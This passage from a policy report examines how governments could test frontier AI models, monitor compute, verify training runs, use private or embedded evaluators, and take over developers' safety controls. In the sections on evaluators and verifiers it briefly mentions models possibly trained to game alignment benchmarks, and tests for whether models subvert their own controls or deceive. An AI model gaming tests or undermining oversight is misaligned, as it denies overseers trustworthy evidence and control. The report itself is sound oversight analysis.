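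The two bodies' output is hard to compare. The American figure counts evaluations, while the British one, from techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), counts models, some of which UK AISI may have tested several times. Neither figure shows whether the testers found anything important. Transformer looked at the published records of testing for GPT-5.6 and for Mythos and Fable, and found several vulnerabilities credited to UK AISI but none to CAISI. CAISI may have reported its findings privately, and Anthropic did credit it with testing Fable 5's safeguards. CAISI seems to be short mainly of money and influence. Transformer describes its technical staff as some of the best in Washington, among them Paul Christiano, who once led work on aligning models at OpenAI.

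The administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments in June 2026, Transformer reports. By the end of the month, Republican Senator Ted Budd had sent a letter asking for publication to resume, according to his office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). The halt was not complete, because NIST, CAISI's parent institute, lists later assessments of Chinese models, including GLM-5.3, which came out in August. Officials can still use unpublished results, but outside experts cannot check them for mistakes.

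CAISI also lacks stable leadership. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has been acting director since then, and in October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Building a good set of tests and a team to run them requires planning roughly two years ahead, which will be hard for a centre with such unstable leadership.

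CAISI may get more money, but perhaps not enough. IFP estimates that it would need $26 million a year for basic testing and $84 million to do everything the administration's AI Action Plan asks of it. The administration requested $27 million for 2027. The House bill to put CAISI into law would authorise $20 million, which Transformer says was the most a House budget rule allowed. FedScoop reports that Jay Obernolte, the Republican behind the FRONTIER Act, offered an amendment to raise this to $100 million but withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know exactly what the centre would need. He was right that the needs are uncertain, but $20 million is less than IFP's estimate for basic testing alone.

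Even IFP's larger figure, $84 million, may include too little for computing power. It sets computing power at 8% of staff and overhead costs, or less than $6 million. That might not be enough if the most informative tests are as expensive as UK AISI expects. Developers could lend computing power, as Anthropic has promised, but the government would then depend even more on the companies it examines.

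The AI Office's testing capacity is smaller than its staff numbers suggest. After Anthropic announced Mythos, a member of the European Parliament asked whether the EU had the technical ability to enforce its rules on such models. The Commission replied that over 40 of the Office's 140 or more employees worked in its AI safety unit, and that most of them had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. In late 2025 the Office had planned to hire another 53 people. MLex's *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* links that plan to centralising enforcement of the AI Act and running a regulatory sandbox, where companies try out products under supervision, so the recruits would not necessarily test frontier models.

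*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) reports that the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone. That is up to four times the size of the present safety unit, although some people elsewhere in the Office also work on these models. If METR's doubling time held until the end of 2029, horizons would double about ten times by then, growing roughly a thousandfold. The trend is unlikely to continue that neatly, but a staffing target for 2030 is a poor guide to whether the Office can test the models of 2027.

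The Office can appoint outside experts to fill the gap. Christoph warns that the pool of independent evaluators qualified to assess frontier models is even smaller than the Office's own team, and developers and other governments want to hire the same people.

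## What does a government need to monitor computing power?

A government can only test a model it knows about. Training a frontier model takes so many chips and so much electricity that it is hard to do in secret. A government that tracks computing power could therefore learn about a powerful model before the developer announces it. It would need to know who owns the chips, where they are, who is using them and for how long. The US government designed most of its current tools to keep advanced chips away from China, and it learns very little from them about what American developers do in the United States.

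### Why compute is easy to see

Very few companies make advanced AI chips or the equipment needed to produce them. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024), many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three manufacturers worldwide, while each item on the nuclear exporters' control list has between 6 and 59. Belfield also thought governments could concentrate on five to ten companies, because few can afford to train frontier models.

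The data centres are also easy to notice. Belfield considered a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP possible by 2030. It would need tens of millions of chips and 5 gigawatts of electricity, about as much as a city of a million people uses.

A developer can estimate compute before training starts, which is another advantage for a regulator. Belfield accepts that regulating models by their dangerous abilities would be more direct, but people often discover those abilities only after training a model or even releasing it.

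But a government can know where the chips are without knowing what they are being used for. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, a 2026 conference paper, points out that computing power is much more "dual-use" than nuclear material. The same chips can train a frontier model, forecast the weather or recommend videos.

### Who knows what

A chip designer such as Nvidia knows how many chips it sold and who bought them, but the buyer may be a server maker or a reseller. The data centre's operator knows how many chips it has installed. Its suppliers know what equipment they sold it, and its electricity company knows how much power it uses. If the operator rents the chips out, its bills show who paid, for how many chips and for how long, though the customer may be a front for somebody else. Only the developer has the full record of a training run.

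| Link in the chain | Who holds the information | What the US government can require |
|---|---|---|
| Chip sale | Chip designers, server makers, resellers | Licences and reports for some exports |
| Data centre | The operator, its suppliers, the electricity company | Checks on customers at some overseas sites |
| Cloud customer | The cloud provider | A licence for large overseas rentals to companies from China and certain other countries |
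| Training run | The developer | No general federal report since January 2025 |

A developer that owns its data centres holds the records for everything after the chip sale, so no cloud provider can contradict its account of what it trained.

### Reporting thresholds

Under the EU AI Act, a provider must notify the Commission if it trains a model with more than 10^25 FLOP, the Act's threshold for systemic risk. The US order that President Trump revoked in 2025 required reports above 10^26 FLOP. According to Belfield, US companies also had to report large data centres and large cloud jobs for foreign customers. In principle, the government could therefore have compared a developer's report with those from data centres and cloud providers.

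A computing power threshold costs a government little to run because developers calculate how much they use themselves. For the same reason, it does little to help the government monitor computing power unless officials can check those calculations.

### Customer checks by cloud providers

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not legally buy advanced American chips could often rent them in another country. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, had decided in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export. It confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore, is suspected of selling this kind of access to Chinese companies, according to McQue's *U.S. tightens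 controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026).

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) changed this on 19 November. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to an overseas data centre if they know it will provide a large amount of compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centres and chip exporters have to investigate their customers, including who owns them. An operator that already had such customers has 90 days to get a licence.

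The rule sets the limit at 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A chip's score is the trillions of operations it can do per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. A chip that does 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers scores 1,000 × 16 = 16,000, so the limit equals 750 such chips. At 40% of their top speed, they would take more than a year to reach even the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The rule therefore applies to customers much too small to train a frontier model in a reasonable time.

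It also adds up the compute at data centres that are linked to work as one. A Chinese developer could still try to rent from several unconnected operators, none of which would see the total. It could also use a front company that an operator fails to recognise.

The rule also requires licences for chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. It exempts companies with US headquarters as long as monthly reports are filed (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). These reports could help officials trace chips abroad.

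The Cloud Security Act, a gentler measure that two members of the House introduced in June 2026, would let American cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). That would help a provider that wants to report a customer but worries about the legal consequences, although a provider that prefers to keep the customer could still choose not to report it.

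### Chip registers, location checks and inspections

Belfield proposes giving every advanced chip a unique identity and recording its owner in a register, which inspectors could then check at random. The United States has no such register. The new monthly reports are a small step towards one, but they cover only some exports.

A register of chips would make inspections much less work. Suppose it lists 100,000 chips at a site and the owner has secretly moved 2,000 of them elsewhere. An inspector who looked for 150 random chips from the register would have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing, since 1 − 0.98^150 is about 0.95. Without the register, the inspector could count the chips in the building but would not know how many should be there.

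Location verification could do some of this work remotely. In one design, a trusted server sends a message to the chip and times the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip cannot be more than 1,500 kilometres away. The owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem further away, but cannot make it seem closer. The chip needs a secret key that nobody can copy, or another machine could answer for it.

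The Chip Security Act would require a way to check whether exported chips have ended up where they should not be. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's own staff privately told him that tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not confirm this, and Foster has nothing from the company in writing.

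The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March 2026 lets the Commerce Department choose among several methods, including location signals and on-site audits, and gives it up to a year to impose one. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who is not a lawyer, argues that the bill should require random audits instead of "periodic" ones, because an owner who knows the date can move chips before the inspector arrives. Nuclear inspectors use short-notice visits for the same reason.

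The Chip Security Act may soon become law. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that the chair of the Senate Banking Committee backed a group of chip bills on 3 December. Five days later, the Act was included in the House's annual defence bill, which Congress was on track to pass within days, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026).

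The committee's version covers only chips sent to foreign countries or moved within them, so it would not help an inspector get into a developer's data centre in Texas. Knowing a chip's location also would not have exposed the kind of business Megaspeed allegedly ran, because someone in China can use a chip that stays in Singapore.

### The Commerce Department's export control staff

BIS would have to enforce most of these rules. Its head, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress in July 2026 that its enforcement unit had more cases and leads than it could handle and should be "orders of magnitude larger" (*FY27 BIS Budget*, 2026). He asked for $301 million for the unit in 2027, up from $122 million, which would raise its positions from 299 to 669 and the number of officials stationed abroad from 25 to 65. In June 2025, BIS had only 12 export control officers overseas, according to Axios' *BIS head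 defends budget hike request* (2025).

The administration requested $450 million and 1,077 positions for the whole Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS looks to significantly expand enforcement in FY 2027* (2026). Only 38 of the new positions are for specialised engineers, who would advise on licences and appear as technical witnesses in criminal cases.

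The bureau has meanwhile lost many experienced people. TTNews' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, a Bloomberg story from 2026, reports that the bureau's headcount had fallen by 101, or 19%, since 2024. The licensing unit had lost nearly a fifth of its 218 people, including at least 15 licensing officers and the director in charge of semiconductor licences. In the first half of 2025, chip companies waited an average of 76 days for certain licences to export to allies, twice the bureau's overall average in 2023. The bureau processed about 25% fewer licences in 2025, but a person familiar with its work attributed part of the drop to a long government shutdown and fewer applications.

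These losses matter more now that the November rule has created a new kind of licence that requires officials to judge who is really behind a cloud customer. Hiring enforcement agents won't make up for a shortage of people who can make that judgement. GAO had already found in 2025 that the bureau had no long-term workforce plan, although its funded positions had grown from 403 to 585 between 2013 and 2024.

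Even with every position filled, BIS would be fully occupied with exports, which range from firearms to supercomputers. Checking how much compute an American developer used to train a model domestically would be a new job, and it would need people who understand how large clusters of chips work.

### Checking one training run

Suppose a developer trains a model on 100,000 chips for 90 days. Each chip can do 10^15 FLOP per second, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another. The share of their top speed that they achieve is called utilisation, and here it is 40%. The cluster therefore does

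100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second.

At that rate it passes the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in about three days and the old US threshold of 10^26 in about 29 days. After 90 days it has done about 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP.

To confirm this, an inspector would need evidence for each number in the calculation. The inspector could get the number of chips from purchase records and a physical count, and their top speed from the chip model. The software that assigns work to the chips records how long each job ran, and the electricity bills should be consistent with those records. If each chip accounts for 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, the cluster would draw about 140 megawatts.

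Utilisation is the hardest number to check from outside. If the developer claimed 12%, the total would come to 9.3 × 10^25 FLOP, just under the old US threshold. The inspector could not verify that claim from the electricity bill, because a chip waiting for data can still draw a lot of power. The inspector would need readings from the chips' performance counters and some assurance that nobody had altered them.

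The inspector can also estimate the computing power used from the size of the model and its training data. Training a standard model takes roughly six operations per parameter (or weight) for each token, or short piece of text, it learns from. A model with a trillion parameters and 52 trillion tokens would need 6 × 10^12 × 5.2 × 10^13, or about 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP. To claim 12% utilisation, the developer would also have to lie about the model or its data, and the inspector could check those claims against the saved files.

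A developer would find it much harder to falsely claim to be below the lower European threshold. With this cluster, it would have to report utilisation below 1.3% for the whole 90 days, which engineers would not believe.

A more plausible lie would be that the chips spent only 30% of their time on this model and the rest on customers' requests and small experiments, which also brings the total down to 9.3 × 10^25 FLOP. To test that claim, the inspector would have to account for everything the cluster did. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls this compute accounting. The operator declares all its jobs, and the inspector verifies them and checks whether enough compute is left over for a hidden training run.

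Comparing the counters with declared jobs can mislead even when the operator is honest, because chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory. A developer might declare a run of 10^25 FLOP when the chips did 1.5 × 10^25. In the example, suppose the counters show 3.1 × 10^26 operations but the declared jobs add up to only 2 × 10^26. The missing 1.1 × 10^26 is enough for a secret run above the old US threshold. But if every declared job took 50% more operations than its nominal figure, the jobs would account for 3 × 10^26, leaving only 10^25 unexplained.

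An inspector could check a developer's account of a training run by repeating a small part of it. Developers save copies of a model's weights at intervals during training. The inspector could pick two consecutive copies at random, train the earlier one on the recorded data, and see whether the result matches the later one and how many operations the training took. This requires access to some of the developer's most valuable secrets, so the developer would probably insist that the inspector do the work on the developer's premises.

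### What governments have tried in practice

The methods with the longest record are simple. Export control officers already check on foreign buyers, and security cameras are standard in data centres. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests using such cameras to check that nobody removes chips or tampers with monitoring equipment. It also proposes checking buildings for hidden rooms and searching suppliers' records for purchases of the other specialised equipment a secret data centre would need. But operators run the existing cameras, so an inspector would need to know that the operator had not edited the footage.

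Methods that could show what the chips are doing are much less mature. Belfield describes a proposal to send mathematical puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run, and the auditor learns nothing about the content of its work. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* proposes recording the data that enters and leaves a cluster, so that the operator cannot later change its account of what the chips did. Neither side has to trust the other's processors. However, the method only covers clusters that the inspector knows about, and the paper does not propose a way to find undeclared chips.

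In June 2025, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rated the feasibility of compute accounting as "medium" and estimated that it would take less than a year. There still seems to be no public example of a government using compute accounting, puzzles or traffic records to check a frontier developer's training run. A government could start with a trial at a publicly owned supercomputer, where it already has access and can stage hidden training runs to see whether inspectors find them.

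### What compute monitoring misses

Better algorithms reduce the compute needed to train a model with a given ability. If that amount fell to a third each year, a model that takes 2 × 10^26 FLOP today would take about 7 × 10^25 next year, which is below the old US threshold, and would fall below the European one in three years. Belfield expected thresholds to rise over time so that they kept covering only a few companies. That limits the regulatory burden, but a model that can help someone make a pathogen remains just as dangerous after another company trains a larger one.

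Developers also use compute after the initial training run to train the model further on particular skills, and a threshold that counts only the first run would miss this. Running the model takes compute too. A model with a trillion parameters needs roughly 2 × 10^12 operations to produce each token. At 10% utilisation, the cluster in the example could produce five million tokens a second, enough to run 100,000 copies of the model at 50 tokens a second each. A government that monitored only training would not know about these copies, although they might do more harm than another training run.

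Training split across many sites is harder to spot. A single site with 100,000 chips draws 140 megawatts, whereas each of 100 sites with 1,000 chips would draw only 1.4 megawatts and could pass for an ordinary data centre. Someone would still have to buy the same number of chips, though. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* says that splitting up training makes inspections for hidden sites less effective, but that whistleblowers and records of who has owned each chip could still work.

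Perhaps the strongest reason to monitor computing power is that it could reveal models a company uses only internally. Training a model takes the same electricity whether or not the company ever sells it, so monitoring could detect a model even when there are no customers to report problems with it. Current law makes little use of this. The EU's duties mostly concern models on the European market. If a developer trained an internal model in its own American data centre, the chip seller and the electricity company would have the best outside evidence of it, but no federal rule requires them to share it with CAISSI.

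## Can private verifiers do the work under state supervision?

The US government's AI testing centre can afford about 43 people, and the EU's AI safety unit has just over 40. A government this short of specialists could leave the testing to private verifiers and use its own staff to supervise them. Private verifiers are non-governmental bodies that check developers under public rules. Some private evaluators have more money than the public ones. METR raised around $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, nearly five times the US centre's funding for the year, although donors may pay it over several years.

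Private verifiers can probably do most of the testing, but developers currently choose their own evaluators and control much of what those evaluators may publish. A government that wants to change this still needs some experts of its own.

### Regulatory markets

The most ambitious proposal is "regulatory markets", from Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. The government sets a target, such as a maximum accident rate. It licenses private regulators that can show how they would achieve the target, and every developer must hire one. The private regulator writes the detailed rules, tests the developer's models and enforces the rules. The government checks whether each regulator's clients meet the target, and can withdraw the regulator's licence if they do not.

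Private regulators would compete to invent better tests and cheaper ways to meet the target, and they could match developers' salaries. Fathom's *Congressional Briefing* argues for building a market in AI assurance before a disaster forces governments to act.

Developers might also shop for the most lenient regulator, as steamboat captains did with inspectors before 1852. Hadfield and Clark expect the government to prevent this by watching the results. That could work for self-driving cars, because officials can count crashes per million miles. But officials can't wait for an AI model to start a pandemic before they act, so for that risk they would have to judge a regulator by its tests.

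*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) points out that there is no settled method for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Developers report scores on alignment benchmarks, but they may have trained their models to do well on those benchmarks. A private verifier could therefore attract clients with an easy test, and the government might be unable to prove that the test was easy.

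### Mandatory audits and the state laws

A legislature could instead require every developer to have an outside auditor check its safety work, much as public companies must have their accounts checked. The developer hires and pays the auditor and gives it access to company records. The auditor then reports whether the developer did what the law and its own safety framework require.

Of the three US states with frontier AI laws, only Illinois requires an outside evaluation. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds that the laws in California, New York and Illinois all centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and to disclose how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing a new model. A developer that used no outside evaluators could probably comply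 by saying so. New York's RAISE Act doesn't require an audit either, but it creates an oversight office in the Department of Financial Services, which already examines banks.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the governor commissioned, advised the state to go further and recommended a "trust but verify" approach. It treated third-party risk assessments as essential, according to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025). The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation warns that without a strong verification requirement, the state may enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases (ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025)). If a developer's framework promised thorough biological testing but the developer ran a quick, easy test instead, it would still publish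 a report saying it had tested the model, and California might learn the truth only from a whistleblower.

AEI defends mandated transparency as the right starting point because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can. This is a good reason not to write particular tests into a statute, but a weaker reason to do without auditors, who could check a developer against a framework that the developer keeps up to date. However, such an audit would be only as demanding as the framework. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic replaced its commitment to pause, so an auditor could no longer have held the company to that commitment.

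*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), from the Carnegie Endowment think tank, gives advice on carrying out SB 53 a year after it passed. It describes the law as a way to gather evidence for later policies. Companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and public bodies check their claims. California still has to settle which companies the rules should cover, how detailed the frameworks should be and how officials should sort through incident reports. Singer and colleagues conclude that the state also needs a stronger set of organisations to evaluate models, enough information about serious incidents, and a response to AI that automates its own development.

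Only a small group of people could do this work. One of the Carnegie report's writers works for the evaluator Transluce, another has since joined Anthropic, and one of the report's advisers has joined OpenAI.

Europe's code of practice requires developers of models that could pose systemic risks to let external evaluators test those models free of charge, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026).

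### A clearing house that assigns the auditors

An auditor has a reason to please a developer that chooses and pays it. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse to act as an intermediary. It would first accredit auditors that meet minimum standards. Developers that opted in would pay a fee to finance the audits, and the clearinghouse would assign an auditor to each developer.

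The best evidence for this idea comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, describes an experiment that changed this. For a random group of factories, a lottery chose each auditor, a central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, and engineers repeated some of the measurements.

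Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for airborne particles, but 59% actually did. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely pass a factory, and the factories cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show that a lottery would have worked without the repeat measurements.

Assigning auditors by lottery would also help less in AI, because few organisations can test a frontier model. If only three had good enough virologists, a developer would get its favourite a third of the time, and each auditor would expect to be assigned the same developer again soon.

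The opt-in fee is a more serious weakness, because a careless developer could stay out. Congress could fix this by making both the fee and the audit compulsory. The Federation of American Scientists prefers supervised private auditors partly because it thinks recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies. But a federal clearing house might also face political pressure, as the accounting board has.

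Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* would put an independent non-profit in charge of a pooled fund, with advice from industry and civil society. This would give politicians less influence over the auditors. But the non-profit could not force developers to give auditors access, so a law would still have to require it.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

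Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to let outside evaluators work inside the companies. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that a test of the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every internal use of a model.

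On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. The six evaluators have company equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can demand redactions in narrow categories set beforehand, such as customer data and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it considers the redactions justified.

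METR's first major report from inside Anthropic shows how much redaction can matter. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks from August and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from this report, a much broader right than the one it described in its October announcement. The work had begun two months earlier, which may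 explain the difference.

METR nonetheless disagreed with its host. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR could publish this opinion but had no power to make Anthropic act on it.

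A committee of the British House of Commons then asked for the unredacted report on AI progress. Anthropic refused on 4 December. Its head of UK and Ireland accepted in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026) that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify, but wrote that the missing information could help other developers move faster. The committee's chair replied the same day in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (Byrne, 2026) that this justified withholding the evidence from the public but not from a committee that would treat it as confidential, and asked for a copy by 11 December.

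A developer that picks its evaluators can also refuse to be tested by one. In September, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to UK AISI for testing, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*.

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It gave each of four organisations a particular job:

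- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to subvert their own controls, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
- METR is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions.
- Transluce is reviewing OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour over six weeks.
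- Goodfire is studying the internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

In September, OpenAI's Sam Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access." NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, the founder of a safety research group, as saying that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators.

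Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved in advance. They cannot publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out similar limits. OpenAI approves the individual evaluators and can request redactions. Transluce may not publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, the models outsiders know least about. The full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is not a public authority.

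### How bank examiners differ

Anthropic compares METR's team to the resident examiners whom regulators place in the largest banks. Both work in the company's offices and see its internal records, but the examiners have far more power.

In the United States, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks through examiners it employs. Federal law lets these examiners examine all of a bank's affairs and question its staff under oath, and obstructing them is a crime. Banks fund the agency through compulsory fees but cannot choose or dismiss their examiners. Senior examiners who leave the agency generally have to wait a year before working for a bank they recently examined.

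When examiners find a serious problem, they report it to the bank as a "matter requiring attention", and the bank must plan how to fix it. If it does not, the agency can order it to act, fine it or remove its executives. If the bank is failing, regulators can close it and hand it to another public body, which protects insured deposits and sells or winds up the business.

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | OCC examiners at a bank |
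|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | METR's donors, while Anthropic supplies free use of its models | Transluce takes no payment, and OpenAI covers the computing | Banks, through compulsory fees |
| Who selects the evaluator | Anthropic | OpenAI, which also approves individual staff | The OCC |
| Who may redact | Anthropic | OpenAI, by request | The bank cannot edit the findings |
| Does a public authority see the full findings? | Anthropic has refused them to a British parliamentary committee | They go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board | Yes, the OCC does |
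| Who can compel a correction | Nobody under the agreement | Nobody under the agreement | The OCC |

Bank law also lets a bank show an examiner legally privileged documents without losing the privilege against anyone else. Congress could protect developers' secrets in a similar way, which would weaken the case for withholding them from a regulator.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to decline the audit, that METR has too few people, and that Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time. Gyges wrote this in September, and METR's later disagreement with Anthropic is some evidence of its independence. METR also states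 in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it accepts no payment for its assessments, but Anthropic can still end its access.

METR's six people are also few compared with the roughly 65 examiners the OCC had at JPMorgan Chase in 2012. Those examiners still failed to stop trades that lost the bank about $6 billion that year, partly because the bank had not given them all the relevant data. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed in 2023, and the Federal Reserve's own review concluded that its supervisors had not forced the bank to fix its problems quickly enough. A government that copied the examiners' legal powers would still need people able to spot problems and managers willing to act on them.

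### How much public capacity do private verifiers save?

Private verifiers save the state some work. METR's study of Anthropic took about 27.5 person-weeks (2.5 × 11). If private evaluators did the same study at five developers twice a year, the work would take 275 person-weeks a year, the equivalent of almost seven full-time jobs at 40 weeks each. The state would not have to hire those seven people, and this estimate covers only one question about each company.

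Private verifiers reduce the state's staffing needs by less once it has to check their work. In the earlier example, an agency needed about 17 evaluators to test 20 releases a year, with eight people on each. If private verifiers took over the testing and the agency repeated their work on one release in ten, it still could not go much below eight evaluators, because testing a single model takes eight people with different skills. The hours alone would require only 1.7. The agency would therefore save about half its evaluators rather than nine-tenths, and it would need extra staff to license the verifiers and handle complaints.

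Repeating the work on whole releases is also a poor way to catch a bad verifier. If a verifier handles five releases in a year and botches one, an agency that rechecks one at random has a 20% chance of picking the botched one. The accounting board can choose from thousands of audits, but there are too few frontier models for an agency to do the same. An agency would do better to repeat a few tests from every release. If a tenth of the verifier's individual results are wrong and the agency repeats 20 chosen at random, it has an 88% chance of finding at least one error, since 1 − 0.9^20 is about 0.88.

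Private verifiers may reduce public capacity, because they recruit from the same small pool of experts as governments. Governments also already rely on them for advice. METR, for example, gives technical assistance to the EU's AI Office and works with UK AISI. An office that learned much of what it knows about testing from METR would find it hard to notice problems that METR's own tests miss.

### What the state must still be able to do

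The state has to set the test, or at least the standard for passing. A verifier that controls both can please its clients by making the test easier or the standard lower. Officials could let verifiers design most of the tests but keep a secret set of their own questions. If a verifier's clients passed its tests but failed the secret ones, officials could ask the verifier to explain the difference.

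To recheck a sample, the state needs the model, the raw results and the unredacted findings. Nobody could repeat METR's analysis of Anthropic from the public version. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, has argued that repeatable tests and the evaluators' expertise matter as well as access. The state would also have to check how well verifiers protect what they learn. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, though METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

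The state must be able to remove a bad verifier, but the threat of removal is credible only if another verifier can take its place, as other accounting firms replaced Arthur Andersen. If only two organisations could assess the risk of losing control of a model, a regulator would hesitate to ban either, and both would know it. The regulator could start with smaller penalties, such as a ban on new clients, while helping other evaluators qualify.

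Finally, a verifier might go bankrupt, lose its donors or fall out with a developer two weeks before a launch. The state then needs a step-in power, which is the legal authority to take over a private body's task temporarily when that body fails. It also needs copies of the verifier's tests and records, and a right of access that does not end with the verifier's contract. METR works at Anthropic by agreement, and if METR closed, that agreement would not give a government team the right to take its place. If the state had that right, the eight evaluators in the example could finish testing one model but could not take over all 20 releases.

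## How could a function pass from developers to the state without a gap?

A step-in power lets a government take over a safety control, but the control stops working if nobody on the government's side can run it immediately. To avoid a gap, the government must know beforehand which controls the developer runs, which of those it could run itself, and what it would need from the developer. US bank regulators prepare for failures in roughly this way, and in March 2023 they reopened a collapsed bank after one weekend. They depended heavily on the bank's staff, and a government that stepped in at an AI developer would probably depend even more on the developer's.

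### The controls a developer runs

A frontier developer runs at least six safety controls. Governments have little or no experience running most of them, so the second column is an estimate of the most a well-prepared state could do.

| Control | What the state could do | Tools and data it would need from the developer | Staff it would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | Perform them | Early versions with and without safeguards, past tests and results | Specialists in each danger, such as hacking or virology |
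| Safeguards against misuse | Supervise them, or perform a cruder version built in advance | A connection to live requests, the filter's code and training data | Machine-learning engineers on call day and night |
| Monitoring of use | Supervise it, and investigate flagged cases | Conversation logs, account records, search tools | Investigators and analysts |
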